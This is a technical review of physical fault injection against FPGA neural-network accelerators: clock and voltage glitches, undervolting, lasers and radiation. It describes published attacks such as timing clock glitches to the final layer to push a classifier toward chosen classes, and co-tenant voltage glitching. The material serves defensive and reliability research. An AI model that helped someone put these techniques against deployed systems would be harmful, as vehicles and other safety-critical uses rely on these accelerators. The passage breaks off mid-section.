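# Physical Fault Injection on FPGA Neural-Network Accelerators: Clock, Voltage, Laser and Radiation Faults

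## How an FPGA runs a neural network and where a fault can sit

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic and wiring depend on bits that the user loads after manufacture. Loading different bits changes the circuit. Engineers use FPGAs to run neural networks in cars, spacecraft and data centres, usually by loading an accelerator, which is a circuit built for neural-network arithmetic. Physical fault injection means deliberately disturbing the chip's clock, its supply voltage or the silicon itself, for instance with a laser, to make the circuit compute wrongly. Natural radiation can cause many of the same faults.

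A fault can make the network's answers wrong without changing the file that holds its weights, the numbers that training produced. This is a failure of model integrity, the property that the deployed system computes the function its owner intended on every input. The severity and duration of the failure depend mostly on which part of the chip holds the error.

### The parts of an FPGA

Lookup tables implement most of an FPGA's logic. A table with K inputs stores 2^K bits, one for each combination of inputs, and outputs the bit that matches the current combination. A two-input table holding 0, 0, 0, 1 is an AND gate, since it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If a fault flips the first bit, the table holds 1, 0, 0, 1 and outputs 1 whenever the inputs agree. The silicon is undamaged, but the table is now a different gate, and its output is wrong only when both inputs are 0.

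Beside the lookup tables are flip-flops, each of which stores one bit and takes in a new one at an edge of the clock signal. A value leaving one flip-flop travels through tables and wires and has to reach the next flip-flop before the next clock edge. The timing margin is the time left over. The wires are short prefabricated segments that routing switches join into longer paths. Kuon, Tessier and Rose (2008), in *FPGA Architecture*, note that most of the bits that define an FPGA's circuit steer signals through this wiring, and most of the rest fill lookup tables. A random flip among these bits is therefore more likely to hit a routing bit than a lookup-table bit.

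Some functions would be slow and bulky if designers built them from lookup tables, so manufacturers put them in the silicon as fixed blocks. One of these, the DSP block, multiplies and adds. In AMD's UltraScale chips, it has a 27-by-18-bit multiplier and a 48-bit accumulator for running totals (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Revealing Untapped DSP Optimization Potentials for FPGA-Based Systolic Matrix Engines*). Older papers use the name Xilinx, the company AMD bought. Block RAM, another fixed block, is on-chip memory for working data.

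Configuration memory holds the bits that define the circuit: the contents of the tables, the positions of the switches and the settings of the fixed blocks. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (Agiakatsikas, Foutris and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial accelerator loaded onto a chip with 143 million configuration bits. The design software marked 59 million of them, or 41%, as essential, meaning that a flip in one could cause a functional error in that design.

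In most FPGAs the configuration memory is SRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off, so dedicated circuitry reloads it from outside the chip at every power-up. Kuon and colleagues give two reasons why SRAM came to dominate: users can rewrite it indefinitely, and it needs no special manufacturing steps, so the chips can use the newest processes. Flash-based FPGAs store each configuration bit as trapped electric charge. They keep their circuit without power and work as soon as they are switched on, but they rely on older manufacturing processes and can be rewritten only a limited number of times.

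The difference matters for radiation. Microchip's *Single Event Effects Immunity of FPGA Configuration Cell* describes the configuration of its PolarFire chips as immune to neutron hits, because the charge sits in an insulating layer that a neutron does not discharge. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it covers only the configuration. The flip-flops and on-chip RAM of a flash-based FPGA still hold ordinary data bits, and its signals can still arrive late. Some FPGAs with on-chip flash use it only to fill SRAM at power-up, so the circuit they run depends on SRAM, as in any other SRAM-based FPGA.

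### One image through the DPU

Much of the evidence on faults concerns one accelerator, AMD's Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU), which AMD supplies ready-made with its internal design hidden. *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems* (Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for running neural networks on AMD's reconfigurable chips.

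The DPU works in 8-bit integers, whereas training normally produces 32-bit numbers with decimal points. A conversion step called quantisation replaces each real value x with an integer q, such that

x ≈ s(q − z),

where s is a scale factor and z an offset, usually zero for weights. Take s = 1/128. A weight of 0.5 becomes q = 64. An error in the lowest bit of q moves the weight by 1/128, which hardly matters. An error in the sign bit moves it by 128 steps and turns 0.5 into −0.5.

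Quantisation changes the network even without a fault. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Deployment of Domain-specific Hyperspectral Image Processors with Application to Autonomous Driving*, put a network that labels the parts of a road scene onto a DPU. A straightforward conversion lowered its accuracy score, the overlap between predicted and true regions, by more than 45%, while a carefully tuned conversion lowered it by 0.18 percentage points. A fault's effect should therefore be measured against the fault-free 8-bit network, because a comparison with the original would count rounding as damage.

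An ordinary processor on the same chip prepares each image and places it in external memory, next to the weights and the DPU's instructions. The DPU fetches the instructions and copies data into on-chip buffers as each layer needs it. The road-scene network takes up 7.4 megabytes, more than the on-chip memory could hold, so the DPU kept accessing external memory, at an average of almost 2 gigabytes per second.

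Then comes the arithmetic. Each output value of a layer is a sum of products plus a constant,

y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where the wᵢ are weights, the xᵢ are values from the image or the previous layer, and b is a learned offset. The largest DPU version, B4096, handles 8 pixels, 16 input channels and 16 output channels in parallel (a channel is one layer of values across the image). That makes 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, which AMD's *Architecture of the DPUCZDX8G* (2023) counts as 4,096 operations. Each DSP block performs two 8-bit multiplications at once, so one bad result from a block can spoil two products.

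The DSP blocks also run at twice the clock rate of the surrounding logic. On the board that Agiakatsikas and colleagues used, the blocks ran at 650 MHz and the logic at 325 MHz, or about 1.5 and 3.1 nanoseconds per cycle. The shorter cycle does not necessarily reduce the timing margin, because the blocks are built to be fast. But Li and colleagues identify the switches that pass data from the slow clock to the fast one as a strain on timing in this design.

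The hardware scales each finished sum back down to 8 bits and applies an activation function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result goes into a buffer and becomes input to the next layer. Replacing negative numbers with zero also removes some errors. If a fault changes a sum from −40 to −90, the result is zero either way.

The last layer produces one score per class. To turn scores into confidences, many networks use the softmax function,

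pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the score of class i. AMD's *Softmax* (2022) describes an optional hardware unit for this, separate from the main array; without it, software on the processor does the job. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the reported class is simply the one with the highest score. Suppose the winner leads by m. If a fault shifts every score by less than m/2, the class cannot change, although the confidence can. An image that the network finds easy, with a wide lead, can absorb an error that would flip a borderline one.

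In *DPUV4E* (2025), a design for AMD's newer Versal chips, the multiplications move to fixed processor cores called AI Engines, while the buffers and control logic stay in the programmable part. Findings about faults in DSP blocks may not apply to these chips.

### Four places for an error

A fault anywhere along this path is either transient or persistent. A transient fault corrupts one computation but leaves no stored bit changed. A persistent fault changes a stored bit and lasts until something rewrites that bit. It is not permanent, because the memory cell still works and can store the correct value.

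| Where the error is | How long it lasts | What clears it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Every image, until something overwrites the bad copy | Reloading the weights from a clean file |
| Configured circuit | Every computation that uses the altered part | Reloading the configuration |
| One running computation | Usually one image | The next run is clean by itself |
| Reported output | One answer | Repeating the run, if anyone suspects the answer |

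**Stored weights** exist in several copies: a file in permanent storage, a working copy in external memory, and fragments in the on-chip buffers. A corrupted fragment in a buffer disappears when the DPU loads the next piece, but a corrupted working copy affects every image. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that an accelerator that only runs a trained network does not normally update its weights, so nothing corrects the error. The error also affects a wide area of each image, because this type of network applies the same weight at every position. A restart helps if the file is clean. If somebody altered the file, a restart loads the damage again, though a hash check on the file would catch the change.

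**The configured circuit** is a fault location specific to FPGAs. A radiation hit on a conventional chip can corrupt data but leaves the gates unchanged. An SRAM-based FPGA defines its gates with bits in memory, so a hit can also change the circuit. Buccellato and colleagues observe that this blurs the line between a soft error and a hardware defect, because one flipped configuration bit behaves like a broken wire or a faulty gate until the system rewrites it, which usually happens only at start-up. The fault remains after reloading the weights, restarting the software if the FPGA keeps its configuration, or switching to another network that uses the altered part. The external copy of the configuration is worth checking, as the weight file is, because the chip loads it at each power-on.

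**A running computation** goes wrong when a flip-flop captures a bad value, for instance because a signal arrived late. In *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks*, Tajik and Ganji (2020) make a similar distinction between altering a network's parameters, which requires a fault in memory, and disrupting its multipliers, adders and activation functions, which usually requires a timing fault. A wrong value in the computation may pass through later layers to the output, but it doesn't affect the next image. The exception is control logic, where a brief error can send data to the wrong address, leaving a persistent fault, or stall the accelerator until someone resets it.

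**The reported output** can be wrong even if every layer ran correctly, because the scores still have to pass through memory, perhaps a softmax unit, and the processor. This is the smallest of the four targets, and the only one where a single flipped bit can change the label without passing through the network's arithmetic. A restart doesn't help once a braking system has acted on the wrong label.

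### What a fault does to the answer

Researchers classify outcomes by comparing a faulty run with a fault-free one. Buccellato and colleagues flipped one configuration bit at a time, ran 500 images after each flip, and sorted the results into five categories. A fault was masked if no image's class or confidence changed, and it caused low degradation if only confidences changed. Degradation was medium if 1 to 50 images changed class and strong if more than 50 did. Halts and crashes counted as timeouts. Agiakatsikas and colleagues classified errors in individual runs as tolerable if the class stayed the same and critical if it changed.

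Silent data corruption is a wrong result delivered with no error signal. It spans more than one of these categories, because it includes shifted confidences as well as misclassifications. A crash is often safer, because the rest of the system can detect it and react.

A fault is called "masked" if no test image revealed it. The altered AND gate described earlier gives correct results until both inputs are 0, and a flipped bit deep in an accelerator might similarly matter only for a combination of values that 500 photographs never produce. Model integrity applies to every input, so a masked fault may still violate it.

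Misclassifications also differ in how much an attacker controls them. In a random misclassification, nobody chose which images would fail or what labels they would get. In a targeted one, which is much harder to achieve, the attacker picks the image, the false label, or both, and ideally leaves every other answer unchanged so that routine accuracy tests look normal. Neural networks tolerate a fair amount of random noise, though Tajik and Ganji warn that small networks may not and that tolerance also depends on training. But Lee and colleagues describe an attack that reduces an 8-bit-style quantised network to guessing by flipping 10 to 20 weight bits, provided the attacker knows the whole network and can calculate which bits do the most harm.

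### Where faults come from

A person with physical access to the device has the widest choice of methods. Car and phone owners have this access, as does anyone who can open a roadside cabinet. Tajik and Ganji class disturbing the clock, the supply voltage or the electromagnetic surroundings as the cheap options, which mostly cause timing faults. A laser costs more and needs more preparation, but it can flip particular stored bits.

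Customers who run circuits on the same FPGA at the same time may share a power supply even if their circuits are logically separate. One customer can then cause faults in another's circuit without physical access to the hardware. In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) used the shared supply to disturb another customer's neural network with voltage glitches, and used on-chip sensors to time the glitches to particular moments in the network's computation. Giving each customer a whole chip removes this source of faults.

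Natural radiation can cause faults without an attacker. Neutrons reach electronics at ground level, and spacecraft are exposed to a harsher mix of particles. One energetic particle can flip a stored bit, an error called a single-event upset. These upsets occur at random times and places, so they would cause a targeted misclassification only by coincidence. Without a mechanism to repair configuration memory, upsets accumulate there until the next reset.

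## How each method makes a circuit produce a wrong bit

Clock glitches and voltage drops cause faults when the clock edge reaches a flip-flop before the correct value does. A particle or a laser can flip a stored bit directly. These mechanisms overlap because low voltage can also disturb memory cells, and a particle can leave a circuit working but slower.

### The setup condition

For a flip-flop to capture the right value, the clock has to satisfy

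clock period ≥ clock-to-output delay + path delay + setup time + skew.

The clock period is the time from one edge to the next. The clock-to-output delay is how long the sending flip-flop takes to output its new value after an edge, and the path delay is how long that value takes to travel through lookup tables and wires. The setup time is how long the value must stay steady at the receiving flip-flop before the next edge. Skew is the slight difference between the times the edge reaches the two flip-flops. *Neighbors From Hell* (Boutros, Hall and colleagues, 2020) gives the condition in this form. *Power supply glitch induced faults on FPGA* (Zussa, Dutertre and colleagues, 2013) subtracts the skew, so skew is positive when the receiving flip-flop gets its edge later.

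The condition has to hold on every path, so the slowest path sets the limit. Design software checks this in advance and leaves some timing margin for manufacturing differences, temperature and ordinary supply noise. A clock glitch uses up this margin by shortening the clock period, while a voltage drop makes transistors switch more slowly, which increases the path delay.

For example, a hypothetical circuit might have a 2 ns clock period, a setup time of 0.1 ns, no skew, and a slowest path of 1.7 ns, including the clock-to-output delay. The path delay and setup time add up to 1.8 ns, which leaves a margin of 0.2 ns. A glitch that shortens one period below 1.8 ns violates the timing condition and causes a timing fault, even if every other period stays at 2 ns.

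Zussa and colleagues describe two ways the flip-flop can fail, depending on how late the signal is. If the input changes just around the clock edge, the flip-flop can become metastable. Its output then hovers between 0 and 1 before settling on one of them, and it may settle on the right one by luck. If the input changes later, the flip-flop reliably captures the previous value. In the example, the first case starts just below 1.8 ns and the second somewhat below 1.7 ns.

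Even a signal that always arrives late causes no error if the old bit and the new bit are the same. The data also affect the delay, because they determine which paths switch, and a gate can take longer to rise from 0 to 1 than to fall from 1 to 0. An accelerator sends different numbers through the same multipliers for each image, so the same glitch could cause errors on one image and none on the next.

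### From current to voltage to delay

Current reaches the transistors from a regulator on the board, through wires and package connections that have resistance R and inductance L. Both cost voltage:

V_drop = I · R + L · di/dt,

where I is the current and di/dt is how fast it changes. Suppose a chip draws 40 amperes through 1 milliohm. That costs 0.04 V. If the current then jumps by 5 amperes within a nanosecond, an inductance of 10 picohenries costs another 0.05 V for as long as the current keeps rising.

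Capacitors on the board and the chip soften such surges by briefly supplying charge. Boutros and colleagues note that the capacitors help less farther away, so the same surge can lower the voltage more in one part of the chip than in another. Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026) add in *PWNN* that, as transistors have shrunk, the steady IR drop has become less important and sudden changes in current more important. A circuit with ordinary average power can therefore still disturb its neighbours if many of its gates switch at once.

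For the effect on timing, Xu and colleagues use a simple approximation. If U is the voltage that remains after the drop, then

delay ∝ 1/U, with U = V_supply − V_drop.

Suppose the example circuit has a 0.85 V supply. Its path delay can rise from 1.7 to 1.9 ns before the setup condition fails. The voltage at that point is 0.85 × 1.7/1.9, or about 0.76 V, so a drop of about 0.09 V causes a timing fault. The hypothetical current surge above would be just enough to produce that drop.

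This model is very rough. It leaves out the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor begins to conduct properly. Zussa and colleagues give a better formula for an inverter, the simplest logic gate:

delay ∝ (2V_t/(U − V_t) + ln(3 − 4V_t/U)) / (U − V_t),

where V_t is the threshold voltage. If V_t is 0.35 V, the same 12% slowdown takes a drop of only about 0.04 V, less than half the earlier answer. Neither number would predict what a real chip does. Part of a path's delay comes from its wiring, which responds less to voltage than transistors do, and the setup time changes too. The drop also has to last long enough, and come at the right moment, to catch the signal on its way. The 1/U rule gives the right direction, but the only way to find the actual voltage at which a design fails is to measure it.

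Different parts of a circuit also fail at different voltages. Sakib, Safarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing*, simulated an adder, a multiplier and a memory cell separately and gave individual bit positions their own error profiles. Bit position matters because carries in an adder generally travel from the low bits to the high ones, so the high bits tend to settle last, and an error there changes the number most.

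### Do clock and voltage glitches cause the same faults?

Zussa and colleagues tested engineers' long-held assumption that voltage glitches work by making signals arrive late, for which they had found no experimental proof. Their FPGA ran AES, a standard cipher that processes data in rounds, with one round per 10 ns clock cycle. They shortened a single clock period in steps of 35 ps until the first error appeared. Then they used voltage glitches to produce errors in the same computation and compared the errors from the two methods.

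Across 140 targeted rounds, 70% of the voltage faults were identical to the clock faults. Another 10% came from a path that was nearly the slowest, and the remaining 20% fell in a neighbouring round. The paper's abstract calls the two sets of faults identical, and *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of fault injection, repeats this. That overstates a 70% match, although late signals can also explain the other 30%. About nine in ten faults from either method changed a single bit, but these were the first errors to appear as the researchers slowly increased the stress. A stronger glitch would normally make more paths fail at once.

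The experiment also shows why voltage faults are harder to time than clock faults. The supply wiring spread out the early pulses, so faults often occurred in two or three consecutive rounds, and the researchers had to add a correcting pulse.

A higher voltage makes logic faster, but Liu and colleagues explain that a brief upward spike can still cause the usual timing fault, because the supply can oscillate afterward and dip below its normal level. Zussa and colleagues tried upward spikes on their FPGA and got no faults.

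An electromagnetic pulse from a coil held near the chip briefly disturbs the voltage inside the chip, mostly close to the coil. Liu and colleagues report two explanations for the resulting faults. Either the disturbance delays signals, or it interferes with a flip-flop just as it captures its input. Experiments suggest both can happen in the same attack.

### Why undervolting can also corrupt memory

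People undervolt chips to save power. Switching power grows with the square of the voltage, so running a circuit 10% below its rated voltage cuts switching power by about 19%. Unlike a glitch, undervolting slows every path in every cycle. It also weakens memory cells, even when every signal arrives on time.

A standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four of them form two inverters in a loop, each driving the other's input, so the cell rests in one of two stable states. The other two connect the cell to the wires that read and write it. The static noise margin is the largest steady noise voltage that the cell can withstand without losing its bit. London (2025), in *Design and Simulation of 6T SRAM Array*, gives a linear approximation for it:

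noise margin = k(V_supply − V_retention),

where V_retention is the lowest voltage at which the cell can hold its bit and k is about 1/2 for ideal transistors. A cell with a retention voltage of 0.25 V would have a margin of 0.3 V at a supply of 0.85 V, but only 0.15 V at a supply of 0.55 V.

Reading a weak memory cell can flip its bit. Before a read, the memory charges the cell's two data wires to a high voltage. When the access transistors turn on, they connect these wires to the cell and pull up the voltage on the side that holds a 0. If that voltage rises far enough, the cell flips and the stored bit is lost. *A 65-nm Reliable 6T CMOS SRAM Cell with Minimum Size Transistors* (2024) describes a way to measure this weakness by how far the cell's own supply voltage can fall before a read flips the cell.

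Cells on one chip fail at different voltages because no two transistors are exactly alike. Van Brandt, Delvenne and Flandre (2024), in *Variability-Aware Noise-Induced Dynamic Instability of Ultra-Low-Voltage SRAM Bitcells*, simulated idle cells at very low voltage. Manufacturing differences mostly determined the failure probability, but ordinary electrical noise also flipped cells that those differences had weakened.

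It is less clear how much of this happens in FPGA block RAM. *MoRS* (Yüksel, Salami and colleagues, 2021) analyses boards whose block RAM has its own supply, rated at 1 V. On one board, errors began at around 0.6 V and increased exponentially as the voltage fell, until the chip stopped working at 0.54 V. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (2020) reports 652 faults per megabit at the crash voltage, or about one bit in 1,600. The faulty positions stayed mostly the same from run to run but differed between chips, even those of the same model.

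Yüksel and colleagues attribute these errors to timing. Stable fault positions don't confirm this, since a slow cell and an unstable cell would both fail in the same place each time. Restoring the voltage fixes the error if the read was late, because the cell still holds the right bit, but a flipped cell stays wrong until something rewrites it.

### Charge from a particle or a laser

A charged particle passing through silicon knocks electrons loose along its track. Each electron leaves behind a hole, a vacancy that behaves like a positive charge. Freeing one electron-hole pair takes about 3.6 electronvolts, so a particle that loses a million electronvolts frees roughly 280,000 pairs, or about 44 femtocoulombs of charge. A small memory node with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad holds only 0.85 femtocoulombs at 0.85 V, so a fraction of the freed charge can be enough to change the stored bit.

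Electric fields inside nearby transistors sweep up some of the charge, producing a short current pulse. The pulse pulls the node towards the opposite voltage while the rest of the cell supplies current to restore it. If the node's voltage passes the other inverter's switching point before the cell recovers, the loop settles in the wrong state. This is a single-event upset, and the smallest charge that can cause one is the cell's critical charge. A single particle can also upset several neighbouring cells.

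Neutrons have no charge, so they don't free electrons directly. A neutron has to hit an atomic nucleus in the chip, and the charged fragments from that collision free the electrons. Most neutrons pass through the chip without hitting a nucleus.

Lowering the supply voltage reduces the critical charge, so undervolting also makes a chip more sensitive to radiation. *SRAM Alpha-SER Estimation From Word-Line Voltage Margin Measurements* (2024) uses a similar link between electrical margins and upsets. It estimates alpha-particle error rates by measuring how far a control voltage can fall before writes to the cells fail.

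Charge that flips a bit in configuration memory or block RAM causes a persistent fault. In ordinary logic, the charge causes only a brief voltage pulse, called a single-event transient, which fades without effect unless it reaches a flip-flop just as the flip-flop captures its input. These transients can occur in flash-based FPGAs even when the configuration is immune to upsets.

Laser light also frees electrons. A photon can do this in silicon if it carries more than about 1.1 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength below about 1.1 micrometres. Liu and colleagues describe how the resulting current lowers the voltage at a node until its value changes, and they compare a laser to an intentional cosmic ray. The comparison fits what happens inside the cell, but the person with the laser also chooses the place, moment and energy, and can repeat the shot. Liu and colleagues report that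 moving the beam slightly can determine whether a bit becomes 0 or 1, though on newer chips a single spot may cover many cells.

Breier and Hou (2022) explain in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* that attackers normally shine the laser through the back of a chip because the front shields its components. They first have to remove the package, and often have to thin the silicon because it absorbs part of the light, and either step can destroy the chip.

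### Accumulated dose

A single-event upset comes from one particle and can happen in the first second of exposure. Accumulated dose is the total energy a chip has absorbed from radiation. Over time, radiation traps charge in the insulating layers of the transistors. This charge shifts their threshold voltages and lets current leak through transistors that should be off. Wang's *Radiation Effects in FPGAs* names supply current and signal delay as the measurements researchers use most often to track this damage.

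Dose can cause wrong bits by using up the timing margin. If it slowed the example path by 12%, the circuit would fail at its normal clock and voltage. Reloading the configuration would not help, because the stored bits are correct and the transistors have changed. Some of the trapped charge leaks away with time or heat, so the transistors can partly recover. Most of Wang's data come from antifuse FPGAs, which store their circuit in permanent connections, so the numbers don't apply directly to SRAM-based chips.

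### How an upset can slow a signal without cutting it

Particles can also cause timing faults without accumulated damage. In most SRAM-based FPGAs, more than 90% of configuration bits control the routing, according to *Delay Monitor Circuit and Delay Change Measurement Due to SEU* (Darvishi, Audet and Blaquiere, 2018). A flipped routing bit may disconnect a wire or join two signals, which tends to cause an obvious failure. It may instead turn on a switch that should be off, attaching an unused piece of wire to a working path and slowing its signal.

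The signal still reaches its destination, but its driver now has to charge the extra wire, so each change between 0 and 1 takes longer. Suppose this adds 0.05 ns to the example path. The path delay becomes 1.75 ns, the margin shrinks from 0.2 to 0.15 ns, and the circuit still works correctly. But under the 1/U rule, a voltage drop of 0.07 V is now enough to cause a fault, compared with 0.09 V before. Another upset on the same path could reduce the margin further. The flipped bit is a persistent fault, but the wrong results may come and go with the data and the supply voltage, which makes the cause hard to find.

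Researchers first observed such delays under proton radiation, according to *Circuit Level Modeling of Extra Combinational Delays in SRAM FPGAs*, which uses circuit simulations to confirm their cause. More recently, Darvishi (2026), in *From Routing Delay Shifts to Silent Data Corruption*, used a neutron beam to test loops of FPGA wiring that oscillate more slowly when the wiring slows down. The loops recorded eight delay events, and some of the delays persisted. A data link on the same chip also delivered 18 wrong values with no error signal, four of them soon after a delay event. Those four cases are weak evidence that routing disturbances lead to silent data corruption, though the abstract presents the results as a demonstration of it and only the paper's discussion is more careful. The eight delay events do support the claim that neutrons can slow FPGA wiring.

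Sensors spread over the chip should give different readings for a voltage drop and a routing upset. *In-Situ Timing Diagnosis of PDN and Configuration-Upset-Induced Routing Delay Degradation* (Darvishi, 2026) compared the two on an FPGA running a signal-processing filter. A nearby circuit that drew a lot of power delayed signals by almost the same amount at all eight monitored locations. Extra wire branches, which represented routing upsets, caused delays that varied between locations and made the timing more variable. Darvishi switched these branches on deliberately, without radiation, and placed them on measurement wires outside the filter's own paths. The delays were therefore local partly because of the experiment's design, although the added wire did slow the signals as theory predicts.

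### Comparing the methods

Published success rates are a poor guide to repeatability. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list success rates of 1.4% for clock and voltage glitching, about 2% for electromagnetic pulses and nearly 100% for lasers, but they also say that precisely timed clock glitches are 100% reliable. The 1.4% comes from work on searching for good glitch settings, which involves many failed attempts. Once someone has found the settings, the same glitch on the same data can work nearly every time.

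The methods differ more clearly in the access they require. Breier and Hou note that a clock glitch requires control of the clock source, which rules out devices that generate their clock internally. Voltage glitching normally requires a connection to the power line, but an attacker can sometimes use voltage-control software or a co-tenant's circuit instead. An electromagnetic probe needs no wiring to the chip and works through a standard epoxy package.

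| Method | Area affected | Precision in time | Persistence | Repeatability | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | All logic on that clock; slowest active paths fail first | One chosen clock cycle | Transient, unless the circuit stores the wrong value | High with the same data and settings | Control of the clock source |
| Voltage glitch | Wide area on the same supply, unevenly | One to several cycles | Transient, unless the circuit stores the wrong value | Good, but harder to tune than a clock glitch | Power line, voltage-control software or a circuit on the same FPGA |
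| Undervolting | Everything on the lowered supply | None; it acts continuously | Errors recur while the voltage is low; flipped cells stay wrong until rewritten | Block RAM faults mostly recur in the same places on one chip | Control of the voltage regulator |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Region near the probe | About one clock cycle | Transient in logic, persistent if it changes a stored bit | Good with a fixed probe position | Probe close to the chip |
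| Laser | From one cell to a small group | About one clock cycle | Persistent in memory, usually transient in logic | High once the chip is ready | Exposed and often thinned silicon |
| Single particle | One cell or a few neighbours | None; strikes are random | Persistent in memory, usually transient in logic | Only the average rate is predictable | None |
| Accumulated dose | All exposed parts of the chip | None; damage builds up gradually | Survives a reload, may partly heal | Gradual trend that varies between chips | None |

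## Experiments with clock glitches

Three research groups have used clock glitches to make image-recognition networks on FPGAs give wrong answers. Each group shortened some clock periods to cause timing faults, without changing the stored weights. The first group made almost every answer wrong, at first by glitching a large share of the computation. The other two used very short glitches and gained some control over which answers went wrong, or how. But all three had control of a clock inside the chip, which an outsider attacking a finished product would not have.

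### Glitching a tenth of the cycles

The earliest of these experiments is in *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection* (2020), by Wenye Liu, Chip-Hong Chang and two co-authors. They attacked nine well-known networks running on an FPGA accelerator. All nine were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The survey *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) explains how the attack worked.

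The accelerator was a DPU, whose DSP blocks run on their own fast clock. The researchers made a copy of that clock, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and added a switch that could send either clock to the DSP blocks. Switching between the two during a run can make a clock edge arrive early. A counter set how often the switching happened. The rest of the accelerator kept its normal clock, so it still fetched instructions and moved data correctly.

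Without any knowledge of the networks, the researchers made eight of the nine misclassify more than 98% of images by glitching 10% of the computation's clock cycles. They needed fewer glitches when they knew the network and the images. For example, they made ResNet50, a common image classifier, misclassify every test image by glitching at most 1.7% of cycles.

The word "imperceptible" in the title means that the attack leaves nothing behind. Once the glitches stop, the timing is correct again and no weight has changed. A clock monitor could still detect the glitches as they happen, and a network that gets 98% of its images wrong is easy to notice.

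In a follow-up on AMD's ZCU102 board, Liu and Chang's team used 118 objects from a photo library that shows each one from different angles and under different lighting. They worked out a glitch pattern from a single picture of an object, then checked whether it still caused errors when the view changed. Patterns with only two glitches per image did so in 55% to 72% of cases, depending on the network. A heavier pattern, aimed at the network's most sensitive layer, succeeded more than 96% of the time under every condition they tested. This is more worrying than the original 98%, because a camera on a moving car never captures exactly the same picture twice. The attacker still could not control which wrong label the network gave.

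### Why the moment of the glitch decides the class

Ordoñez and Yang gained some of that control in *Derailed* (2024). They ran three ImageNet networks, converted to 8 bits, on a DPU on AMD's KV260 board. They too switched the DSP blocks between two copies of the clock. The clock ran at 500 MHz, so a normal cycle lasted 2 ns. The copies were three-quarters of a cycle apart, so switching one way can leave as little as 1.5 ns between clock edges, and switching the other way can leave as little as 0.5 ns.

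They first looked for the most vulnerable part of the computation. Over thousands of runs, they moved a single 4 ns glitch through the whole inference and measured accuracy on 300 images. Accuracy fell most when the glitch came near the end, while the DPU was computing the network's last layer.

An error in an earlier layer often disappears before it reaches the end of the network, because the activation function removes negative values and pooling steps shrink each layer's output by summarising neighbouring values. The last layer, called fully connected because each of its outputs depends on all its inputs, produces the class scores. The system then only has to pick the highest score, so no later layer can remove an error made there.

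| Network | Time in last layer / whole run | Accuracy at the worst moment | Images moved into the chosen group of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | 19 µs / 3.73 ms | 20% | 81% |
| ResNet50 | 37 µs / 8.52 ms | 10% | 93% |
| MobileNetV2 | 33 µs / 2.83 ms | 15% | 92% |

The last column shows the new result, for which Ordoñez and Yang used 30,000 images, about 30 per class, and counted how many were classified into a group of classes they had picked. A group of 16 classes would normally receive about 1.6% of the images, but with a glitch lasting 10 clock cycles it received most of them, almost regardless of what they showed.

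This works because the DPU computes the class scores in order, one batch at a time. The later a glitch occurs in the last layer, the further down the list the damaged scores are. A glitch halfway through the layer affects classes around number 500. Ordoñez and Yang found this linear relationship in all three networks. They did not need to know the weights, because the accelerator sets the order regardless of what the network has learned. In *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation*, Ordoñez and Yang (2024) later defended against such attacks by shuffling the order of the batches, so that an attacker can no longer tell which classes a glitch will hit.

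The size of a batch limits the attacker's precision. The largest DPU version computes 16 output channels at once, and in the last layer each channel is a class. One clock edge serves all 16, so a glitch can corrupt them together. An attacker who wants class 470 can aim only at the batch that runs from 464 to 479. When the researchers built DPUs with batches of 8, 12 and 16 classes, the number of damaged scores changed to match. (Their printed formula for the affected range leaves out a multiplication by the batch size, which would put class 464 in a range starting at 29, but the surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.)

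Targeting a single batch does not require extremely fine timing. ResNet50's last layer processes 63 batches in about 37 µs, or roughly 0.6 µs per batch. That is about 300 cycles of the DSP clock, so a 10-cycle glitch fits easily within one batch. The experiment with longer glitches is consistent with this. Errors arise when the clock switches to the second copy and again when it switches back. When the two switches were 2 µs apart, the errors fell in different batches, and two groups of classes gained predictions instead of one.

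Damaging 16 scores at random can make one of those classes win because only one score has to jump. The scores are 8-bit numbers from −128 to 127, and the glitch raised some and lowered others, leaving a few close to the limits. Lowering a score rarely matters, since nearly all classes were going to lose anyway, but raising one to near 127 usually makes its class the winner. Suppose each damaged score had a one-in-five chance of jumping high enough, independently of the others. A batch of 8 would produce a winner 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), and a batch of 16 would do so 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). Real errors are not independent, but the experiment showed the same tendency. The 16-class version was the easiest to steer, although more parallelism also makes the attack less precise.

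The attacker can therefore choose the batch, although the errors determine the class within it. ImageNet often gives related classes neighbouring numbers, with dog breeds in one long run, so choosing the batch may be enough for an attacker who wants the network to output any dog breed. However, each success rate averages only three glitch moments, so the researchers measured success for only three of the 63 batches in each network.

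Ordoñez and Yang contrast the few cycles they glitched with the 10% glitched in the 2020 attack, which would have meant more than 400,000 cycles per image on their ResNet50 run. The contrast is a little unfair, because the ZCU102 follow-up had already caused errors with two glitches. Their main advance was choosing which wrong answers the network gave.

### Skipping a class in the final comparison

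In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) attacked the step that compares a network's output scores, without altering the scores themselves. Their network recognised handwritten digits and ran on a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add units that pass data to their neighbours. Small accelerators like this often replace softmax with a simpler circuit, argmax, which finds the class with the highest score.

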